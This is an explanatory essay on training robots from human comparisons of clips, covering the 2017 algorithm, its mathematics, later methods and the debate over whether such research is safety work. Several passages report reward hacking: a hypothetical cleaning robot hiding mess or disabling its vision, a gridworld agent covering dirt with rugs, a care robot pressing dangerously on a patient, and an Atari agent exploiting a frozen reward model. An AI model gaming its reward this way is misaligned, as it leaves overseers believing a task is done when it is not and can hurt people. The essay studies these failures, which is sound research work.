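# Learning from Human Preferences in Robotics and Continuous Control: Capability Gains, Safety Claims and Research Policy

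## How a robot learns from human comparisons

Preference-based learning trains a machine from people's judgments of which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. A person watches two short recordings and picks one, often repeating this with several hundred pairs. A learning algorithm turns those choices into a rule for acting. Researchers use the method for tasks in which people can tell good behaviour from bad but would struggle to express the difference as a formula. Its best-known descendant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a common step in training chatbots. The 2017 algorithm behind it learned on simulated robots and video games.

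### A robot, a sponge and a dirty table

A robot arm wiping a table needs a new command for each joint many times a second. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, controlled a pair of six-jointed arms this way, sending new joint positions and gripper commands 50 times a second. The commands are real numbers, so a joint can go to 31 degrees, 31.2 degrees or anywhere in between. Engineers call this continuous control, to distinguish it from problems such as chess, where the machine picks a move from a list. The policy is the learned rule that produces the commands. It takes in camera images and current joint angles and outputs the next joint positions. It is usually a neural network, whose weights are adjusted during training.

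Reinforcement learning adjusts a robot's policy by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm changes the policy to make behaviour with a higher total score more likely. What the robot learns therefore depends on the reward function. To train a robot to clean a table, somebody has to write a function that takes the robot's sensor readings and returns a high number when the table is getting clean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this task and scrambling an egg as examples of goals for which it is unclear how to construct a suitable reward.

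Table wiping shows why it is hard to write a robot's reward by hand. *Robotic Table Wiping via Reinforcement Learning and Whole-body Trajectory Optimization* (Lew, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google robot trained to clean up spills and crumbs. The natural reward for spills is the amount of liquid that ends up on the wiper. Because the robot cannot observe that amount, the researchers rewarded the change in the image of the dirt from one wipe to the next. Crumbs needed a different reward, based on how close they lay to the middle of the table, because a wiper pushes crumbs around without picking them up. The training objective also included a separate penalty for dirt that fell over the edge, since that dirt disappears from the image too.

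Other hand-written rewards for tidying a table take different forms. In *Harmonic Mobile Manipulation* (2023), progress on the task has a weight of 100 and finishing it adds 20, with smaller rewards for approaching the table and bringing the gripper closer, and a deduction for every step taken. Rewards that give credit for intermediate progress are called "shaped". The "CleanTable" task in *VLMgineer* (2025) measures cleaning only by how far some coloured cubes have moved towards a circle, while one of the three reward terms for pushing garbage into a tray in *SLAC* (2025) rewards the robot for looking at the garbage. The task itself doesn't determine whether progress should weigh 100 or 50, so engineers find such numbers by trying them out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight papers whose authors described their design process when asked, and in all eight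 the reward was tuned by trial and error. Language models can now reduce the human labour in this process by doing much of the drafting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes candidate rewards as program code, an algorithm trains policies under them, and the model revises the code based on the results.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Push-Wiper* (2026) reports that while a robot wipes, its wrist camera loses the view and its arm often blocks the external camera. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (2024), a robot had to stand up a dustpan, but the vision system could not find the dustpan while the robot was handling it, so the robot could receive the success bonus only after letting go.

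*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns a high reward when it detects no mess. Such a robot might cover a mess with something opaque, or disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means behaviour that scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Even with a perfect dirt sensor, the robot might knock over a vase because the route through the vase is quicker. An engineer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but an office contains many other things a robot could break, and the engineer would have to think of them all.

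It is easy to deliberately produce an agent that hides a mess instead of cleaning it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty, where a cleaning agent could carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. The reward came from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt. After 500 training episodes, the agent covered two patches of dirt with rugs and carried none to the bin. Osei designed the world to contain this loophole, so the result illustrates how the failure works but is weak evidence of how often real robots would behave this way.

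People have little trouble seeing whether a table is clean. In *Cleanly-DINO*, Röfer, Shekarriz and colleagues (2026) developed a learned visual measure of cleaning progress, but they still showed before-and-after photographs to people in an online survey to find out how well their real robot had wiped up ketchup and mustard. Across 60 responses, the robot averaged 3.64 out of 5 and human wipers averaged 4.39. Preference-based learning draws on this ability to judge a result without being able to define it.

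### Four kinds of human input

Comparing clips is one of several ways a person can teach a robot, and these methods differ most in what the person must be able to do.

To give a demonstration, a person has to perform the task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the policy then learns to imitate the recording. This requires skill at doing the task with the robot's body, which is different from skill at doing it by hand. Christiano and colleagues point out that demonstration fails for robots with many joints and a shape very different from a human's. Demonstrations also generally need an interface made for the particular environment, according to *RLHF-Blender* (2023).

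An intervention requires the same operating skill as a demonstration, plus good timing. The person watches the robot, notices that an attempt is going wrong, takes over, and steers it back. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a correction covers a few steps and makes sense only relative to what the robot was doing, whereas a demonstration usually covers a whole attempt and makes sense on its own. Amin and colleagues used interventions heavily but acknowledged that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even expert operators vary in quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtle things like overall speed.

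A person can label an attempt as a success or failure without knowing how to operate the robot. They only need to know what counts as success and check whether the attempt achieved it. In the espresso task of Amin and colleagues, success meant finishing a double shot within 200 seconds without spilling coffee or dropping parts. The label is easy to give but contains little information. It does not identify which movement ruined the shot, and as long as a robot fails every time, all its labels are identical.

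A person comparing two recorded clips of a robot only has to judge which shows better behaviour, even if both are very bad. For example, a robot that has so far only twitched may move towards the table in one clip and away from it in the other. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in continuous control.

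Once collected, the four kinds of feedback can be converted into one another fairly easily. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats a correction as a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred to the original, and a demonstration as one in which the demonstrated behaviour is preferred to random movement. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) and *OHP-RL* (2026) both extract comparisons from moments when a human took over a robot. The four kinds therefore differ more in what the person does than in the mathematics used afterwards.

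### The 2017 algorithm

Earlier systems that learned from comparisons handled small problems or relied on features that engineers had picked by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the idea work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

The obstacle was human time. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can score all of it. Their solution was to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would say, and to let its output serve as the reward. People then judge less than 1% of what the machine does, and the reward model fills in the rest. Three processes run at the same time:

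1. The policy acts in the simulator. The reward model scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those predicted scores. The simulator itself supplies no reward.
2. A program cuts the recordings into clips of one to two seconds and sends pairs of them to a person. The person answers that the left one is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell.
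3. Supervised learning, the standard technique for fitting a network to known answers, fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The first process sends recordings to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends an updated reward model back to the first.

The three have to continue together because the policy keeps changing. As it improves, the robot gets into situations that appear in none of the early clips, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start, the model captured only part of the goal and the policy pursued that part. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, repeating the same rally endlessly. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. After that, the rate of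 questions fell in proportion to $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of training time steps, so people were answering half as often at step 2,000,000 as at the start.

Clip length was a compromise. Longer clips gave the algorithm more information per answer but less per frame, while very short ones wasted raters' time because people needed a moment to work out what they were looking at. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

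The researchers told the contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better for each robot. For the Ant, a simulated four-legged machine, the first priority was standing upright, with speed to the right as the tie-breaker. People therefore still specified the goal, in English and in order of priority, and the method translated it into a function of sensor readings. The standard simulator ends an attempt when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers removed those endings. With 700 human answers per task, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as ones trained on the benchmark's own rewards.

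### Several reward models and a choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models because a single model's predictions give no indication of how reliable they are. They trained each model on a random sample of the human comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons could appear more than once and others not at all. For each model, they also set aside about 37% of the data to check for overfitting. The algorithm then put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to produce the reward for the policy.

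The program also used the three models to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see, had every model predict the answer to each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the models put the chance that the first clip wins at 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair, and at 75%, 73% and 71% for another. The program would choose the first pair, because either answer would substantially correct at least one model. An answer to the second would mostly confirm what all three already predict.

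Choosing the pairs with the widest spread in predictions is a reasonable way to use limited human attention, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ideally, pairs would be chosen by how much an answer would improve the final policy. The researchers acknowledged that the spread in predictions is a crude proxy for this.

### From a choice to a number

A person's answer is a choice and the policy needs a number. The link between them is a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score when the robot observes $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$. Add up the scores over each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is then

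$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The gap between two clips' total rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the scores add up to 3.0 for the first clip and 2.0 for the second. The formula gives a predicted probability of $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2})$, or about 73%, that the person picks the first clip. Sums of 13.0 and 12.0 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. The comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and the algorithm rescales the scores to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

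People also sometimes press the wrong key or look away, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, the prediction becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

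$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big),$$

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip in comparison $i$, and $y_i$ encodes the answer. A choice of the first clip sets $y_i$ to 1, a choice of the second sets it to 0, and a tie sets it to one half. For the pair with sums of 3.0 and 2.0, the loss comes out as follows (with natural logarithms):

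| The person's answer | Loss from the plain formula | Loss assuming 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | none; the pair is dropped | none; the pair is dropped |

A surprising answer produces a larger loss than an expected one, and a larger correction. In the plain formula, the gradient on the gap between the two sums is equal in size to the difference between the predicted probability and the person's answer. Suppose the predicted probability that the person will pick the first clip is 0.73. If the person picks the first clip, training widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27. If the person picks the second, training narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. A tie counts as 0.5, so training narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.23.

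The allowance for random answers hardly changes the result in this example, but it matters much more when the model is confident. If the sums differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and that one mistake can change the model a lot. The allowance reduces the loss to about 3.

This problem does not arise in much of the robotics literature, because no people are involved. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research on robots replaces human raters with a program because of cost. The program scores clips using a known reward function and always picks the one with the higher score. Such synthetic preferences are useful for experiments, and Christiano and colleagues used them too. But the program doesn't make the mistakes that tired or confused people make, so a method that works on its answers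 has not yet been tested on human ones.

A reward model can learn only what raters can see. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large joint torques. Torque is not visible in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the benchmark.

### Training without a reward model, and training on a score

Two later variants rearrange the parts of this scheme.

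One method drops the reward model. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues began by objecting to the formula above, which assumes that people compare clips by the total reward in each. If the robot is rewarded only when the sponge reaches the stain, two clips in which it never arrives both total zero, and the formula predicts that people will choose either one equally often. But a viewer would prefer the clip in which the sponge is moving towards the stain. People seem to judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available, a quantity called regret.

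This change of assumption allows a policy to be trained directly on comparisons. In a common version of reinforcement learning, which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, the advantage of an action (how it compares with what the best policy would do on average) equals a constant $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy assigns to it. So $\alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\pi$ is the policy and $s_t$ is the situation the robot is in. (Hejna and colleagues also give later steps less weight.) If $\alpha$ is 1 and the log-probabilities of the actions add up to −2.0 in the first clip and −3.0 in the second, the predicted preference for the first is 73% again. Training now adjusts the policy's own weights, making actions from preferred clips more likely relative to actions from rejected ones,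 without reinforcement learning. On simulated manipulation tasks, this method matched earlier two-stage methods while running 1.6 times as fast. Direct preference optimisation, used for language models, also trains a policy directly on comparisons. The drawback of training this way is that there is no separate reward model to score new behaviour that nobody has judged.

The other variant also learns a score but gives it to the policy as an input. Amin and colleagues did this with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used human demonstrations, success labels and interventions, but no comparisons. From the labels they built a simple reward of minus one for every step, zero at a successful end, and a large deduction for failure. A second network learned to predict the total future reward, which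 for successful attempts means predicting how many steps remain. An action has a high advantage if the prospects after it look better than expected.

During training, the policy receives each recorded action with a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The policy therefore learns what each kind of action looks like from both good and bad attempts, and operators set the text to positive when they deploy the robot. This step does not depend on where the score comes from, so a reward model fitted to comparisons could in principle supply it.

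### Capability gains and safety gains

Either variant, like the original algorithm, may make a robot better at its task, less dangerous, or both. A capability gain is a change that lets a robot complete a task it could not complete before, or complete it more often, faster, in more places or with less human help. A safety gain is a change that reduces the unintended harm a robot does to people or their surroundings while doing comparable work. The second definition follows Amodei and colleagues, who define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design.

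Capability and safety do not always improve together. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot whose job was to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy did well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. By the benchmark's measure, that policy was more capable than one that never reached the arm, but it was certainly no safer. Conversely, a table-wiping robot that stops moving whenever someone walks into the room will hurt fewer people but will also get less cleaning done.

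Suppose the table-wiping robot used to knock over glasses, and raters kept choosing the clips in which the glasses stayed upright until the robot learned to wipe around them. This is a safety gain, because fewer people get cut or soaked. The robot has also gained a capability, since it can now clean a laid table without someone clearing it first.

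## The case that comparisons extend what robots can learn, and the case against

Christiano and colleagues expected comparisons to improve capabilities. Deep reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on problems with a well-specified reward, which many tasks lack. They wrote that "overcoming this limitation would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" and might extend the reach of machine learning in general. Nine years of experiments, most of them in simulation, provide evidence on whether they were right. A sceptic would say that in most of these experiments researchers got better at recovering rewards they already had.

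### Four premises

The argument from that limitation to new robot skills has four premises:

1. For many useful tasks, nobody can write an adequate reward function.
2. For some of these tasks, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour on the robot either.
3. People can still tell a better attempt from a worse one.
4. The robot needs few enough of these judgments that people can afford to give them.

If all four conditions hold for the same task, comparisons let a robot learn something that neither a hand-written reward nor imitation could have taught it. A task that is easy to judge but has a good reward function doesn't support the argument, and neither does one that an operator can demonstrate.

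The claim that some rewards cannot be written can mean two things. It may mean that no engineer could write the reward, however much effort they put in, in which case comparisons make new tasks possible. Or it may mean that writing the reward takes more work, or leads to worse behaviour, than comparing clips. In that case comparisons save labour, which is useful but a smaller claim. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gives examples of rewards that engineers did build, presumably with some difficulty, by adding hardware such as accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

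### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested their algorithm on eight tasks with known rewards from a standard set of simulated robotics problems: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant, a swimmer, a reaching arm, and two pendulums to balance. They hid the reward from the algorithm, trained the robot on comparisons, and then used the hidden reward to score the result.

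For each robot, the researchers ran the algorithm with 700 human answers and with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. They also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched the true-reward results on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward, even though synthetic labels contain no information that the reward lacks. The researchers suggested that the reward model may have learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward, which would make it easier to learn from.

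Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant, where they did significantly better. The instruction to put standing upright first helped the robot learn. The benchmark's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and less useful. Human judgment therefore supplied something the formula lacked on this robot, though an engineer who noticed the effect could have rewritten the bonus.

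The human results need some caution because each comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so part of the Ant's advantage may be luck. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, answered the questions for the Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm for lack of time.

At the contractors' pace, 700 comparisons take less than an hour, which is good evidence that collecting judgments can take little time. It is also fair evidence that people who know nothing about the algorithm can recognise progress, although their instructions gave them a lot of help. The instructions for the double pendulum even included a rule for comparing a clip in which the pendulum was high for a while and then low with one in which it stayed in between.

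The eight tasks provide no evidence about whether robots can learn from comparisons when a reward function can't be written, because all eight had written reward functions. Each reward function was a second-degree polynomial in the robot's measurements, and the researchers remarked that a simpler method would have been enough if they had cared only about these tasks.

Enduro, a driving game in the same paper, comes closer to a task that the true reward could not teach. The player has to overtake other cars, and a beginner pressing buttons at random rarely manages it. Human raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their answers beat the one that the same kind of algorithm learned from the game's score. Another algorithm had done about as well from the score alone, though, so the true reward could teach the task. On Qbert, a game about hopping between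 blocks, human answers didn't get the player past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing, which suggests that people can't always recognise a better attempt.

### Backflips

The benchmarks checked that the method worked, but its ultimate purpose was to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two of the simulated robots. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. The researchers gave the comparisons themselves and presented videos as evidence of success, without a score or an outside judge.

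The Hopper is a single jointed leg, so it is plausible that no operator could have demonstrated the flip, though the paper reports no attempt to do so. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, the team spent two hours writing a reward function that produced a flip, but the flip was "a lot less elegant than the one trained simply through human feedback".

So it is possible to write a reward for the backflip. The episode supports the smaller claim that comparing clips took about half as long as writing the formula and gave a more elegant flip. Even this rests on one attempt at a formula, by people who had a stake in the comparison method and who also judged which flip was more elegant. OpenAI's conclusion was similarly modest, that feedback could often let people specify a goal "more intuitively and quickly". It also looks possible to write a reward for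 the one-legged Half-Cheetah, by rewarding forward speed and adding a penalty whenever the other foot touches the ground.

A better case that some rewards can't be written down comes from a task that already had a written reward. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues trained the simulated Walker on its benchmark reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. They then answered 200 comparisons themselves, and the Walker learned to use both legs. The benchmark reward was close to what people mean by walking, but did not fully capture it. An engineer can fix the formula only after noticing the one-legged gait, whereas a person comparing clips can reject that gait without having predicted it.

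A convincing test of the argument would start with a task that engineers had failed to write a reward for in a fixed number of hours and that operators had failed to demonstrate. A robot would then have to learn the task from comparisons, and people outside the project would judge the result. Neither the 2017 experiments nor the Walker came close to this standard.

### Rewards hidden from the learner

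Most later research stayed with tasks that had known rewards and relied on synthetic preferences. Cost was one reason. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave another, which is that waiting for people makes it too slow to evaluate many candidate algorithms. In their benchmark, an algorithm's score for walking robots is

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after training on comparisons}}{\text{average return after training on the true reward}},$$

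and for robot arms it is the success rate.

A normalised return of 1 means that the robot did as well when trained on comparisons as when trained on the reward used to generate the synthetic answers. This score helps show how many labels an algorithm needs, but it can't show that comparisons teach a robot something no reward could, because every task in the benchmark must have a reward. All four tasks in *B-Pref* also have shaped rewards, so engineers had already done the reward design that comparisons are meant to spare them.

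Other studies have the same limitation. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved guarantees for a method of choosing informative questions and found in experiments that it competes with reward-based learning after few queries. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a program answers some questions by comparing how good two actions are relative to the best possible policy, so generating those labels requires having already solved the task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes data from real robots, but the comparisons there come from pairing a successful attempt with a failed one and marking the success as preferred, so they add no information to the success labels.

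There is a reasonable defence of testing these methods on tasks where researchers already know the reward. The learning algorithm sees only the answers to comparisons, never the reward itself. If it can work out a reward that researchers have hidden from it, it can presumably work out one that exists only in a rater's head. Checking an estimation method against known values is also ordinary good practice.

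Benchmark scores can't settle whether comparisons let robots learn tasks whose goals nobody can put into a formula, which are the tasks the enabling argument is about. Benchmarks contain only tasks whose goals somebody has managed to write that way. A network that learns a quadratic function of joint positions from 700 comparisons might need vastly more to learn when an egg is properly scrambled.

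In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested how much human error matters by building several programs that answer imperfectly. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another was less reliable the closer the two clips were in reward, and a third gave more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 algorithm both did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the programs that could give wrong ones. On a simulated four-legged robot, a program that could declare a tie or skip a pair when both clips were poor was more useful than one that always chose correctly between the two. Label counts from error-free programs therefore probably understate how many human answers a task would need.

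### From 900 comparisons to 50

Tests with synthetic preferences do measure how many labels a method needs, and that number has clearly fallen. Christiano and colleagues had thought there was little to gain from reducing it further, since 5,000 answers for one of their video games cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for computing. Later researchers still considered human feedback too expensive and kept looking for ways to use less of it.

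*PEBBLE* made two main changes. Before anyone answers a question, the robot explores on its own, with a reward for reaching situations unlike any it has been in, so the first clips give the rater varied behaviour to judge instead of twitching. The algorithm also keeps all the robot's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so that old attempts remain useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, three simulated robots learned to walk or run as well as they did from the true reward. The updated 2017 algorithm fell short of its own true-reward baseline even with as many as 2,100 labels.

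Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, worked on overfitting. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows, so a reward model with few labels becomes more and more certain about those few and worse at judging new clips. Bai and colleagues trained the model to give the preferred clip a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$ instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a gap of

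$$\log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 2.9 for the $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 that they used. They also made the policy's estimates of future reward more cautious by drawing on actions the robot had already tried. On six tasks with 100 to 4,000 synthetic labels each, their robots averaged 94% of the score that an algorithm with the true reward achieved. PEBBLE averaged 53% with the same labels.

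A comparison constrains only a clip's total score. Whether a clip's three steps score 1, 1 and 1 or 3, 0 and 0, the predicted answer is the same, yet most methods go on to train the policy on the scores of single steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this flaw by giving every action in a clip $\tau$ the same weight, proportional to $\exp(A(\tau)/\lambda)$, where $A(\tau)$ is the clip's total score and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favours the best clips. The policy then imitates recorded actions according to their weights.

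With 500 labels per task, this method succeeded in 78% of attempts on average across ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57% for imitating all the recordings equally and 63% to 67% for weighting single steps. With 50 labels, it succeeded in about 51%, compared with 46% for plain imitation. The labels came from an expert policy that the researchers had trained on the true reward, and a quarter of the recordings were of that expert. The comparisons improved on plain imitation, but the resulting robots still did worse than the expert, which succeeded about 95% of the time.

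The table covers only simulated continuous control. Its last column counts behaviours that people taught without using a benchmark's reward.

| Study | Tasks with a known reward | Comparisons per task | Tasks with human answers | Behaviours taught by people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 8 | 350 to 1,400 | 8 | 2, from 800 and 900 comparisons |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | 9 | 400 to 1,400 for walking and running | 0 | 4, from 50 to 200 comparisons |
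| Bai and colleagues | 18 | 100 to 4,000 | 12 | 4, from 50 comparisons each |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 14 | 50 or 500 | 2 | 0 |

Human answers are less rare in this research than sceptics suggest. For twelve tasks, Bai and colleagues reused comparisons that other researchers had collected from people with experience of robotic tasks. On four of these, in which a simulated Ant finds its way through a maze, training on the human answers gave an average score of 58.7, compared with 58.8 for a standard algorithm given the true reward. On four robot-arm tasks, the scores were 77.0 and 78.6. These results support the premises that people can recognise better behaviour and that 100 to 1,000 of their answers can be enough. They don't support the premise about demonstrations, because the arm tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can into a bin, use recordings of people operating the simulated arm.

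Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people from outside their team, who each made 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. Each training run used one person's answers. On the door-opening task, the better version of the method succeeded 86% of the time, against 74% for plain imitation. On the button-pressing task, both versions succeeded roughly 57% of the time, against 45% for imitation. Both tasks have good rewards, but 50 answers from one ordinary rater were enough to improve on imitation.

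The Hopper's backflip sums up the record rather well. Teaching it took 900 comparisons in 2017, 50 in 2021 and 50 again in 2025. The three papers share no standard for a good backflip, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but an eighteenfold reduction is hard to dismiss. Yet in 2025 researchers were still using the same simulated trick to illustrate what human feedback makes possible.

### Robots that learned without comparisons

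Lee and colleagues wrote in *PEBBLE* (2021) that reinforcement learning with a human in the loop "has not yet been widely adopted". *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes obstacles that remain. When a robot learns from comparisons as it goes, its users have to stay involved throughout training, and its clumsy early exploration may endanger them or the hardware. People have used comparisons on some physical machines, including drones and exoskeletons, but Bai and colleagues and Taranovic and colleagues worked only in simulation.

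One way to avoid the danger is to train from existing recordings, as Taranovic and colleagues did. But the policy then learns by imitating the better parts of those recordings, so somebody must already have a robot or an operator that can do the task reasonably well. The enabling argument rests on the assumption that neither is available.

Engineers also found other ways to teach robots difficult tasks. The 2017 paper had offered table cleaning as a task with no obvious reward, but five years later Lew and colleagues wrote rewards for it. Language models that draft reward functions also weaken the smaller claim, because comparing clips has to be quicker than writing a reward function, and that writing keeps getting easier. Amin and colleagues' espresso robot learned without comparisons, partly from success labels.

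These robots don't refute the enabling argument. Lew and colleagues' rewards covered only spills and crumbs, and a robot that also had to avoid knocking over glasses would need a reward that covered more. Success labels are human judgments too, so Amin and colleagues also depended on people's ability to recognise success. But the 2017 paper was quick to conclude that tasks with no obvious reward need comparisons, and engineers have since taught robots some of those tasks without comparisons. For a task like making espresso, the case for comparisons depends on whether they teach a robot more per hour of human effort than success labels or takeovers do.

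## The dispute over whether feedback research is safety work

The researchers who developed the 2017 algorithm taught simulated robots from human comparisons partly because they wanted a way to make AI systems do what people intend, a goal called alignment. A robot that learns a backflip from human judgments is a small example. Some other people who worry about dangerous AI think this work did harm, because systems that do what people want are easier to sell and attract more investment. Both sides accept that human feedback makes AI more useful, but they disagree about whether research with that effect reduces the danger from AI or brings it closer.

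### Oversight that people can afford

The safety argument for feedback research predates the robot experiments. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted AI accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough. Even with a good objective, a system can cause accidents while it learns, for example if a cleaning robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

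"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when fully checking its work takes too long to do often. The owner of an office-cleaning robot might care about how happy they would be after looking at the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. That check won't catch a robot that throws out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers.

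"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed several ways to reduce the need for expensive judgments, including training what is now called a reward model on a few of them. It named robot locomotion as a natural candidate for trying this with rewards from a human. Within a year, Amodei and Christiano, two of its six authors, were working on such an experiment. The paper also said the technique would probably be useful for reinforcement learning whether or not it helped with safety, so the capability gain did not surprise the people who proposed the technique.

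Christiano and colleagues linked the difficulty of writing a reward for tasks like cleaning a table to the wider concern about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. They wrote that being able to communicate people's actual objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing that concern.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research programme on the same idea. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the correct behaviour. The second assumption is why comparisons are attractive for a robot that nobody can operate.

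Some outcomes are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate. Training an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, would require someone to read and judge each novel. Leike and colleagues suggested first training simpler agents, also from human feedback, to summarise the plot, check the grammar and track the characters. A person could judge the novels with their help, and the novel-writing agent could then help people train a more capable one. They called this recursive reward modelling. They did not know whether small errors would grow from one round to the next.

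They also required the method to be "economical". If aligned agents cost more or performed worse than other agents, developers would have a reason to build the others instead. On this view, a feedback method must be competitive to work as a safety method, so its usefulness is part of the safety case, though critics consider that same usefulness a drawback.

Those who proposed the programme warned that success was not guaranteed and thought reward hacking might be its greatest weakness. An experiment on an Atari game had already shown the problem. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used its scores to train a new agent. During training, the predicted score rose while the real game score fell sharply.

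### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes how OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moved from robots to language. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered running the first experiment on synthetic preferences, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human answers would be more compelling. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford tried the method on an older type of language model and decided the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined around then, was more convinced that language was the domain to study, and started a larger team in 2018.

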